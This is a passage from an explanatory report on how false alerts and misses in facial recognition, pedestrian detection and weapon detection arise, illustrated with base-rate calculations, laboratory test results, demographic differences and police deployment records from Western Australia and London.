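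OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from an American forensic science body, accepts that false alerts may outnumber correct ones even in a good system, because few of the people scanned are on the watchlist. It recommends judging systems by their error rates rather than the number of alerts, which leaves out the many people the software correctly ignores. Error rates are sensible for comparing two products, since the number of alerts depends on the crowd, but harm depends on the number of false alerts. If officers act on every alert, 50 people a day face a mistaken stop, however many others pass without an alert.

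### How false alerts grow with the list

The step from one comparison to a whole list is short. If $f$ is the probability of a false match with one entry, the probability of no false match with it is $1-f$. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of no false match with any of $N$ entries is $(1-f)^N$, and the probability of at least one is

$$a = 1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf \quad \text{when } Nf \text{ is small.}$$

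Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, uses the example of a system that wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 when it checks a claimed identity. That may be good enough for an office door. If the same system searches a list of 200 people, a stranger has an 18% chance of matching somebody. With 2,000 people the chance is 86%, and with 10,000 a false match is practically certain.

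Operators can compensate for a longer list by raising the threshold. Daugman, who works on iris recognition, explains in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that tiny adjustments are enough for irises, because high scores between different people are extremely rare. Faces need larger adjustments, which reduce detection more. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of software for the police, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved the false alerts. To keep false alerts constant with a list ten times as long, the threshold would therefore have to rise by about 12 points. Starting from a threshold of 45, that would reduce detection from about 94% to about 88%.

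The same test suggests where real software might fall in the table above. Seven false alerts in 3,988 passes, against a list of 180,000 images, is about one per 100 million comparisons. The laboratory then calculated rates for shorter lists by reducing the false alert rate in proportion to list size, which gave one false alert in 5,700 passes for 18,000 images and one in 57,000 for 1,800. For the largest crowd it filmed, about 38,000 people in a day, that would mean around seven false alerts with the 18,000-image list and probably none with the 1,800-image list.

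This division is valid only if the software searches a list by making $N$ separate comparisons. According to *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from the US standards institute NIST, most software does this but a significant minority does not. Some products adjust their scores so that the false positive rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. If Corsight's software did this, the rate for 18,000 images would still be the one in 570 that the laboratory measured for 180,000, and the crowd of 38,000 would produce about 67 false alerts instead of seven.

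A single value of $f$ can also conceal differences between groups. NIST's model gives each pair of groups its own rate, so that a passer-by from group $i$ sets off a false alert with probability

$$a_i \approx \sum_j n_j f_{ij},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of entries from group $j$. One special case in the note is software that confuses people only with others of their own group, and does so equally often in every group. If a list holds 800 men and 200 women, a man who is not on it is then four times as likely as a woman to set off an alert. The software is equally good with both, and the difference comes entirely from the list.

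### Relatives, lookalikes and poor images

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and has the same small chance of error, which is not true of relatives. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, set the threshold so that software wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of unrelated people. At that setting, five accurate algorithms matched identical twins more than 99% of the time and same-sex fraternal twins 78–85% of the time. A threshold high enough to separate twins would reject too many genuine matches for the software to be useful. The problem persists in newer work. Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, tested whether software could tell if two photographs showed the same celebrity or the celebrity and an identical twin. It was right just over 76% of the time, compared with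 50% for guessing.

Identical twins account for three or four in every 1,000 births, as Zang and colleagues note, so a watchlist of 1,000 people probably includes a few who have an identical twin. Suppose the innocent twin of someone on the list walks down the imagined street every day on his way to work. With the best software in the table, the formula predicts one false alert every 20 days, but he would set one off almost every day, increasing the total about twentyfold.

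Unrelated lookalikes cause the same problem as twins, but to a lesser degree. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) found that unrelated people in its datasets rarely received similarity scores as high as those of twins. But if one pair in a million is that similar, software that compares 50 million pairs a day will encounter about 50 such pairs daily. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) draws on several earlier studies to report that a longer list also makes a strong lookalike more likely to appear at the top of the results.

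If $f$ is the true average false match rate over all the pairs that the software compares, the expected number of false matches per passer-by is $Nf$ even when the errors are dependent, because expected values add whether or not events are independent. Dependence can, however, concentrate the errors on a few people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, all seven false alerts came from three of the 401 volunteers. Most people will never set off an alert, while a few may do so on every shopping trip. The average is wrong when testers measure $f$ on unrelated strangers but the police then scan brothers of people on the watchlist.

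The effect of poor images depends on how the search works. With a fixed threshold, they mainly cause misses. When Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues degraded the pictures they searched with in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026), a threshold set for good pictures at worst accepted fewer than 2% of the people who were on the list, while it still rejected nearly everyone who wasn't. If an investigator takes the best-scoring candidate without any threshold, blur and low resolution make it more likely that the wrong person ranks first, as *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found. If the stored picture is also poor, the software may match two people simply because neither is recognisable. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) traces this to the way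 recognition software represents such faces, which puts them all close together. A live system with good custody photographs will therefore mostly miss people in bad light, while a search with a blurred still from a shop camera may name an innocent person.

### From false alerts to injuries

A false alert injures nobody until someone or something acts on it. The expected number of people injured per day is a product of four factors:

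$$H = n \times a \times c \times s.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people examined, $a$ is the probability that a given person triggers a false alert, $c$ is the probability that a false alert gets past whatever check follows, and $s$ is the probability that the resulting action injures the person.

Suppose that operators on the imagined street let through one false alert in ten, and that one mistaken stop in 1,000 ends in an injury. There would then be 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.005 injuries a day, or one every 200 days. With a false match rate of one in a billion, there would be one injury in about 550 years. But if the police sent armed officers to every alert that passed the check, and one stop in 50 ended in an injury, the software with the higher false match rate would lead to an injury every ten days.

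Scale can increase both $n$, through more cameras, and $a$, through a longer watchlist. Ten times as many passers-by and ten times as many watchlist entries together produce about 100 times as many false alerts. The human check may also get worse, because an operator with 5,000 alerts a day cannot look at each one for long. Speed mainly increases $c$. Automatic braking leaves no time for a human check, so its $c$ is 1. Speed also increases $s$, because a person can talk to a police officer who has stopped them by mistake but cannot call back a missile. A more severe response also increases $s$ and makes each injury worse, which $H$ does not capture unless it weights injuries by seriousness.

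The easiest factor to get wrong is probably $c$, which has to include every route from the alert to the action. At Kenwood, police came even though the reviewers had rejected the false alert, so a calculation that used only the reviewers' accuracy would have wrongly put $c$ close to zero. The value of $c$ also has to reflect how well the check performs on false alerts in particular, because many of the cases that confused the software will confuse a person too.

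The same multiplication applies to a robot that stops when people approach, with misses in place of false alerts. Suppose a worker comes within reach 100 times a day, the sensor misses one approach in a million, and one miss in ten causes an injury. A single robot then injures someone about once in 270 years, so the plant that owns it will almost certainly consider it perfect. A manufacturer with 10,000 of these robots in use should expect an injury every ten days.

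### When to act on an alert

Failing to act on a correct alert also does harm, so the rule for opening the gate applies here. An officer should act only if $p$, the probability that the alert is correct, exceeds $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ is now the harm from acting on a false alert and $C_{FN}$ is the harm from failing to act on a correct one.

The base-rate formula gives $p$ = 1.8% for the worse software, so an officer should stop the person only if missing a sought person is at least 55 times as bad as stopping an innocent one. This might hold for someone on the way to commit a murder, but is unlikely to hold for a shoplifter. For the best software the formula gives $p$ = 95%, so the stop is worthwhile even if stopping an innocent person is up to 18 times as bad as missing a sought one.

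A milder first action lowers $C_{FP}$, and therefore the probability $p$ needed to justify acting. Suppose that arresting an innocent person at gunpoint is as bad as letting a sought person go, and assign each a harm of 100. An arrest then requires $p$ to be above 50%. If a polite question does an innocent person a harm of only 1, asking it requires about 1%, and the 1.8% from the worse software is enough. The question also produces evidence. If it clears 99% of the innocent people and mistakenly clears 5% of the sought ones, the 50 false alerts a day fall to 0.5 and the 0.9 correct ones to 0.86. The probability that a remaining suspect is the right person is now 63%, which is above the 50% needed to justify an arrest.

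But if the milder action prevents only a fraction $e$ of the harm that a sought person would do, the bar rises to $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+e\,C_{FN})$. If half the sought people ran off when an officer spoke to them, the bar for asking the question would rise to about 2%, and 1.8% would fall just short. There must also be time for the milder action, and the crew of the Gettysburg had only seconds.

Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out, but people put up with them because leaving a building is a small inconvenience and the rare real alarm saves lives. A school's gun detector is also meant to detect a rare event, but sending armed police to an alert is far more dangerous than evacuating a building.

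### Why accidents are hard to predict

Multiplying $n \times a \times c \times s$ assumes that someone has identified the ways a wrong result can lead to harm, and that each factor stays constant when the others change. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson have given different explanations of why these assumptions often fail.

Perrow set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see as they happen. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so nobody can pause it to work out what is happening. Complexity lets small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone can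 intervene. Perrow concluded that serious accidents, even if rare, are inevitable in systems with both properties. He also argued that extra safety devices can make things worse because they add new interactions. Copying the Kenwood alert to more people probably looked like an extra precaution, but it created another way for the alert to reach the police.

Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a problem of control. A system must stay within certain limits, such as "no officer sets out on a cancelled alert", and people, software and organisations share the job of enforcing them. An accident happens when this control fails, often because someone has a wrong or outdated picture of the situation, and it can happen without any component breaking. The principal at Kenwood, for example, acted on an alert that was no longer valid. On this account, an engineer should ask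 who enforces each limit and how they find out that it is about to be broken. This approach is more hopeful than Perrow's, but it doesn't produce a probability.

Critics object that Perrow's theory is hard to test. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so after any accident a supporter can classify the system as complex and tightly coupled. Perrow may also have underrated what good organisations can do. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, which carried out dangerous work for years with remarkably few serious accidents. They credited constant training, people checking one another's work, and a willingness to let whoever is closest to a problem take charge of it.

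The political scientist Scott Sagan replied with *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming close calls behind a record that had seemed to prove the optimists right. A good record may owe a lot to luck, and a theory of rare accidents also predicts long periods without one. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory even harder to refute, since both an accident and decades without one now fit it. Perrow's two properties are more useful as warnings to designers than as a forecast. A school district can give its reviewers the power to block a dispatch without first deciding whether accidents are inevitable.

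### How long a clean record has to be

It is possible to calculate how much a record without failures proves. Let $p$ now stand for the probability of failure in one trial. The chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who sees no failures can rule out a given $p$ with 95% confidence if this chance is 5% or less, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

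Showing that a machine fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours would require running it for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure. If it failed once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours, or 5,400 years. A thousand machines could do the original test in three and a half years, but only if they were all alike, worked in the conditions that matter, and kept the same software throughout, because strictly speaking each update that could affect safety restarts the count.

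The number of trials in the National Physical Laboratory's test is easy to overestimate. At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts in 3,988 passes, which by this rule puts the rate below about one in 1,330 for a list of 180,000 images. But only 401 people made those passes, most of them about ten times each, and false alerts tend to come repeatedly from the same faces. If some people nearly always set off an alert and others never do, the test amounts to 401 trials, and it shows only that fewer than about one person in 134 nearly always sets off an alert. Counting each comparison with a listed image as a trial would give more than 700 million, but that overstates the evidence even more because the comparisons all involve the same 401 faces.

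More volunteers would help, but OSAC considers it almost impossible in practice to measure false alerts with volunteers alone, because an accurate system makes too few errors to measure until there have been thousands or tens of thousands of passes.

### What calculation cannot supply

These calculations depend on inputs that someone has to measure or guess. Nobody knows how many listed people walk past a police camera, because people the software misses leave no record. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance for British forces, the only way to measure detection is to put known people, such as police officers, on a special list and count how often the system recognises them as they walk past. Officers who know about the test may be detected more often than a fugitive who wears a hat and whose listed photograph is old. The number of false alerts in actual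 use is also uncertain. OSAC warns that an operator may dismiss a correct alert as false, and that some people leave before anyone can confirm who they are.

The probabilities $c$ and $s$ are often close to guesses, and the errors multiply. If each of the four factors in $H$ could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 81 in either direction. With an estimate of one injury every 200 days, the true rate could then be as high as two or three a week or as low as one in 44 years. Rough inputs can still be enough to answer some questions. A police force using a system with a false match rate of one in a million would face dozens of false alerts a day on the imagined street, whatever the value of $s$.

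A small-scale user also can't rely much on an average. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a system in use meets only a limited number of cases, so the actual harm can be much greater than the expected harm, even if the developers calculated the expectation perfectly.

$C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$, the weights given to false positives and false negatives, differ from the other inputs because no experiment can determine how many mistaken arrests are as bad as one missed murderer. Societies are also inconsistent about how many deaths they accept. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that people accept hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft.

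## Laboratory tests of recognition accuracy

Calculating how many people a face search will wrongly flag requires error rates, which mostly come from laboratory tests. Testers run the software at a fixed threshold on pictures of people whose identities they know, and count its mistakes.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of Cognitec's software, which British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory had pictures of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. It added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, and searched this database with 3,513 other pictures of the volunteers. It then ran 3,914 searches in which the volunteer's own photograph was missing from the database, so any match had to be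 false.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches where that person was in the database. But software with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the right person isn't there.

| Threshold | Right person missed | Person absent, but the software returned someone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
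| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.70, a vendor could truthfully call this product 99.8% accurate without mentioning that a third of the searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match. In *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 slide set, Grother, Ngan and Watson of NIST advise anyone who hears that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" to ask for the database size and the corresponding false positive rate.

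Testers also have to decide what counts as a mistake. The National Physical Laboratory counted a search as failed if the software could not process the picture, but it excluded comparisons between a pair of identical twins when it counted false matches. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST removed pictures that it had included by accident, such as tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. The correction was reasonable for a test of portraits, but street cameras will also capture faces on T-shirts.

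### Technology, scenario and operational tests

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes three kinds of test. One of them, the technology test, runs software on stored images. Grother and colleagues recommend it for comparing products because it is cheap and repeatable and works at a very large scale. A technology test does not record whom the camera rejected or what human reviewers did with the results.

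In a scenario test, volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of the place where it will be used. Testers can vary the lighting and watch how people behave in front of the camera, but time and cost limit them to a few hundred volunteers, and they can't repeat a run exactly. A scenario test of a face-controlled gate could show that the camera is too high for wheelchair users, a problem that a test on stored portraits would miss.

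An operational test measures the system in its real location with its real users. Its results come closest to actual performance, but the testers don't know which users are impostors and may never find out.

A technology test can be mistaken for another kind of test when it uses video from real deployments. For its 2026 test of Corsight's live face recognition, the National Physical Laboratory used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, with volunteers walking through real crowds. The laboratory classes this as a technology test because it replayed the recordings through the software afterwards. No officer received an alert or had to decide whether to stop anyone.

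### NIST's face search results

NIST runs the best-known technology test of face search. Developers submit their software for free, and NIST runs it on images they never see. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier to police and border agencies, announced that it had come first in most parts of the latest round, including a search of police mugshots of 12 million people. It also said its errors in matching visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. Readers can't tell from a ranking or a relative improvement how many people the software misses, because a 40% reduction could be a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

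Earlier rounds give a better idea of accuracy. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a threshold where one in 1,000 searches for people not in it gave a false match. Accuracy had improved quickly before that. Grother and colleagues show that Rank One Computing, an American developer, cut its miss rate from 31% in 2018 to below 0.3% in 2023, on a database of 1.6 million and with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. Software from before 2020 is therefore a poor guide to what a buyer can get today, although some police forces still use it.

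These low error rates depend on good pictures. NIST's main collection held 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018). In the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), NIST warned that its lowest error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

### Poor pictures and old pictures

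Grother and colleagues write that a face search will succeed every time if the software is a recent leading product, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the search image has not been manipulated and has only limited quality problems. Most of the difficulty in practice is in meeting those conditions. In their examples from a database of 12 million, leading software found the right man from photographs of him in sunglasses, in deep shadow and even in full profile, but for another photograph of him the correct entry was not among the first 50 candidates. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them.

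The National Physical Laboratory's still pictures were of good quality, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any that were blurred. The 99.91% result therefore does not apply to dark stills from shop cameras, which police often use for searches.

The laboratory's street videos were a harder test. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognised 84% of the volunteers' passes on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus. The laboratory notes that this difference was slightly larger than the one between demographic groups, and that some of the differences between groups arose from which volunteers attended on each day. All five days were bright and sunny, so the range could be wider if the tests included rain or winter evenings. The organisers had also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

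Ageing reduces face recognition accuracy most in young people. Grother and colleagues report a test in which Clearview AI's February 2024 software ran 3.8 million searches of a database of 1.6 million border photographs. When the search picture was ten years newer than the stored one, the software missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males in what was apparently the youngest age group. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Software that easily finds a 40-year-old from a photograph taken at 30 may therefore have trouble finding a 25-year-old from a police photograph taken at 15.

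### Differences between groups

Both types of error differ between groups, but for different reasons. According to Grother and colleagues, false negatives vary by a factor of about three. One American algorithm, for example, wrongly rejected between 0.16% and 0.54% of people depending on their country of birth. The main cause they describe is that many cameras underexpose dark skin and so lose detail the software needs, which a better camera helps to capture.

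False positive rates can differ by a factor of 1,000 between demographic groups. Even with excellent photographs, they are higher for women, for the very young and the old, and for people of African and Asian origin. Grother and colleagues hold the developers responsible, since they could train their software on more varied faces. Some algorithms from Chinese developers make their fewest false matches among East Asians, which suggests that the training data matter more than anything inherent in the faces.

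The National Physical Laboratory found both kinds of difference in the Cognitec software.

| Group | False match when the person is absent (threshold 0.80) | Right person missed (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, so groups no longer differed in how often they were falsely matched. At that setting, however, the software missed Black people significantly more often than white people. The threshold police choose for this software therefore affects whether groups differ in false matches or in missed matches.

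When police search custody photographs, a false match may lead detectives to treat someone already in the database as a suspect. The laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for people in the same demographic proportions as they arrest them. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would account for 9% of these candidates, although they make up 1% of arrests. White men, who make up 69% of arrests, would account for 29%.

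These proportions might not hold in the real police database. The laboratory used about 30,000 photographs from each group, whereas the police database holds more than 19 million, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. If the mix of people in the database resembles the arrest figures, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test did and more than 400 times as many of white men. Since the software mostly confuses people with others of their own group, false matches of white men would probably rise much more steeply than the test suggests.

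The absence of false matches at 0.90 is also less reassuring given the size of the real database. Finding none in 3,914 searches is compatible with a false match rate of up to about one in 1,300. If false matches grow in proportion to the database, a search of 19 million pictures could return a wrong person up to 8% of the time. The true upper limit is higher, because the searches involved only 401 different people.

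#### What the police did with the results

When the Home Office published the Cognitec results in December 2025, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias before, despite regular contact. Wilding and Boffey report that police forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Laboratory tests can measure the trade-off between finding more suspects and naming more innocent people, but they can't ensure that police forces choose the more cautious option.

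Some of the criticism applied to an old version of the software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the laboratory tested a version from 2020, which Cognitec has since updated several times. The results still describe what police were using, because the database still ran that version.

The government plans to replace the Cognitec software with software from Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the same collection of volunteers. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) says that, at certain settings, the new software is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups. This assurance depends on users keeping to those settings, since even the Cognitec software gave no false matches for any group at a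 setting of 0.90.

The accuracy of live recognition also depends on settings. The National Physical Laboratory expects Corsight's software to set off a false alert for about one in 375 passes by Black women at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. Guidance for British police suggests staying below one in 1,000, so the laboratory judged this setting inequitable. The official summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, lists 50 among the thresholds tested but gives results only for 55 and 63, where the differences were not statistically significant.

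The "not significant" result at 55 offers little reassurance, because only three volunteers set off any false alerts. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off about five of the seven, in roughly half of her walks past the camera. One such person is too few to show whether Black women in general face a higher risk. The laboratory acknowledges this, but a reader of the summary could easily conclude that the test had ruled out a difference.

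### Pedestrians and workers

Track tests of cars are closer to scenario tests, since they include the sensor, the software and the brakes. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a test of how clothing affects automatic braking at night. The institute drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore plain black in some runs and reflective material in others. The Forester hit it once. The other two hit it in more than 80% of their runs and generally failed to slow down when it wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing.

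Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the result is worrying. The strips are meant to protect road workers by making them easier for drivers to see, but they may make workers harder for a car's software to detect, perhaps because bright bands on a dark background don't look much like the pedestrians in its training data. The Forester's results show that equipment already on sale could avoid the problem.

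In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs and found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. The gap doesn't measure how much more often cars would hit children, because a moving car takes many pictures each second, and a detector that misses a child in one may find the child in the next. Single photographs can also make a system look better than it is, because they don't test tracking from one moment to the next, which failed in Tempe.

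A test in which every dummy stands upright does not measure accuracy for a worker who is crouching or lying under a machine, although an industrial robot may encounter those postures every week. The number of tests needed grows quickly when conditions are combined. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort the conditions that degrade a car's camera, such as scratches, dirt, misalignment and low light, into five groups. Their illustrative lists contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations. Testing each group separately would take 252 tests, but testing every combination across the groups would take more than 80 million. They propose that a requirement to detect pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres away should name the camera conditions under which it must hold. Testers would then at least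 know which conditions they had not covered.

Good results in one condition may not carry over to another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied detectors that find cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They chose thresholds that kept the share of false detections below a limit at close range or in clear weather, then applied them unchanged at long range or in rain. When they counted each frame of the recordings separately, the share exceeded the limit in the new condition for some thresholds. In rain, a standard measure of how well the detector separates correct from false detections did not fall, so a tester who looked only at that measure would have missed the problem.

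Some thresholds stayed within the limit, but mostly by discarding the majority of correct detections. A car could meet a false detection target this way while missing most of the traffic around it, so a false detection rate means little unless the tester also reports how many correct detections the system kept.

Patel and Jung also repeated their analysis with each continuous recording as one unit, because successive frames show almost the same scene. Counted this way, neither of the two widely used datasets they examined was large enough to show that the detector met any of the limits. Their detectors looked for cars, but the statistical problem is the same for pedestrians, and it resembles the one that arises when 401 volunteers each walk past a camera ten times.

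### Weapon detectors

There is much less public evidence on the accuracy of weapon detection. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied the technology, told Undark in *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how valid they are in the real world. ZeroEyes, which sells camera software for detecting guns, says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many guns the software missed and how many harmless objects, such as phones, umbrellas and clarinets, it flagged.

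One outside test measured a miss rate, but for walk-through scanners rather than cameras. The BBC reported in 2022 and 2023 that scanners from the American company Evolv had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs at a US centre for the security of sports venues. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but even 22% would be alarming for a school that has replaced its metal detectors with these scanners. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts.

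In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert's gun detection software was running. According to Omnilert, he did not show the weapon within view of the cameras that ran the software. A better benchmark of how well the software recognises guns in test pictures would not have covered this failure, because the school's protection also depended on where the cameras were and how many of them were connected.

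### The case for standard tests

Developers argue that standard tests are the only fair way to compare products. If one police force uses NEC's software and another uses Corsight's, their results will differ because of the light, the crowd and the watchlist as well as the software. NIST tests every developer's software on the same pictures, at the same false positive rate, and keeps the pictures secret so that nobody can train on them. IDEMIA Public Security calls the evaluation one of the industry's most demanding and operationally relevant. NIST also includes webcam pictures from the southern US border, many of them poor, so the usual complaint that it tests only good portraits is out of date.

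The developers are largely right about comparison, and the fall in Rank One's miss rate would be very hard to establish any other way. The best product in the test may not be the best for a particular buyer, because rankings can change with the type of picture and the population. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the top product's results are accurate enough to act on.

Laboratory tests leave out some factors that affect how a system performs in use. The National Physical Laboratory states that the ability of human operators to correct bias is beyond the scope of its evaluations, yet the Home Office relies on trained operators to make the decisions. Resistance to deliberate deception needs separate tests. NIST tested 82 algorithms against masks, printed photographs and similar tricks, and none worked well against all of them. A school or police force could sensibly use a standard test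 to narrow the choice to a few products, then try those with its own cameras and staff and the response it plans to send.

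## Records from systems in service

Unlike a laboratory testing volunteers, a police force running live face recognition cannot know who everyone in the crowd is. It can count the faces scanned, the alerts raised and the people officers stopped. The error rate it reports depends heavily on which count it divides by.

### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia used marked vehicles with cameras at 43 locations to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, registered sex offenders, missing people and others of interest. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts (nine of them incorrect) and 122 arrests. The nine errors were 0.00065% of scans, which the force cites as a sign of high accuracy, and 3.1% of alerts.

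Both figures are correct. The first estimates the risk to someone not on the list who walks past the camera, about one in 153,000 per pass. The second estimates the risk that an officer responding to an alert is approaching the wrong person, about one in 32.

The number of faces counted equals about 45% of the state's population, as Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* notes, but someone who walked past ten times was presumably counted ten times. Repeated scans also raise a person's chance of setting off a false alert. A commuter scanned 400 times a year by a fixed camera on her route would set off a false alert about once in 380 years on average, and a close lookalike of someone on the list would do so far more often.

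The share of wrong alerts fell during the trial. In the first three months, eight of 209 alerts were wrong (3.8%), from 905,117 scans, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. Only one of the remaining 83 alerts was wrong. The drop could easily be luck, since nine errors in 292 alerts are compatible with a long-run share from about 1.4% to 5.8%.

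The share of alerts that were false is low partly because of who was on the list. In Western Australia the software raised a correct alert for about one face in 4,900, whereas in the earlier example of a shopping street only one passer-by in 50,000 was on the list. Officers in Western Australia identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders, about half the number of correct alerts. Unlike a fugitive, who can turn round on seeing the signs, a registered offender who isn't wanted has little reason to avoid a police van. Adding such people to a list produces more correct alerts and so reduces the share that are false, without making the software better at telling strangers apart.

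The type of crowd matters for the same reason. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or about one per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,200 everywhere else. At the trial's average rate of error per scan, one or two of those 15 alerts (about 10%) would be false. Three of the 15 led to arrests and seven to conversations with registered offenders. The published summary does not explain the other five.

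### London's police and London's railways

The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, has the largest published record. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025, and *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) adds the number of alerts. The British Transport Police, who police the railways, ran a separate trial at London stations. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, counts false alerts and matches up to June 2026.

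| | Western Australia | Metropolitan Police | Railway trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 1,380,882 | Over 3 million | Over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 292 | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts as a share of scans | 0.00065% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 3.1% | 0.5% | 100% |
| People spoken to after a false alert | 9 | 6 | Not given |
| Arrests | 122 | 962 | 0 |

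The Metropolitan Police and the railway trial had the same error rate per scan. But about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts was false, while the railway system produced only one alert, which was false.

The railway police would have had more than 200 correct alerts by June if listed people had been as common at the stations, and as easy to detect, as in the Metropolitan Police's deployments. The shortfall may be because the railway police used a shorter list, wanted people avoided the cameras, or the software missed them. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial went on to scan more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000 without leading directly to an arrest.

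The Metropolitan Police had not published a 2026 edition of its annual report by early November. SW Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives similar figures for 2025 as a whole, with more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's commissioner mentioned 12 false alerts "last year", apparently meaning 2025.

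#### Eight of the ten were Black

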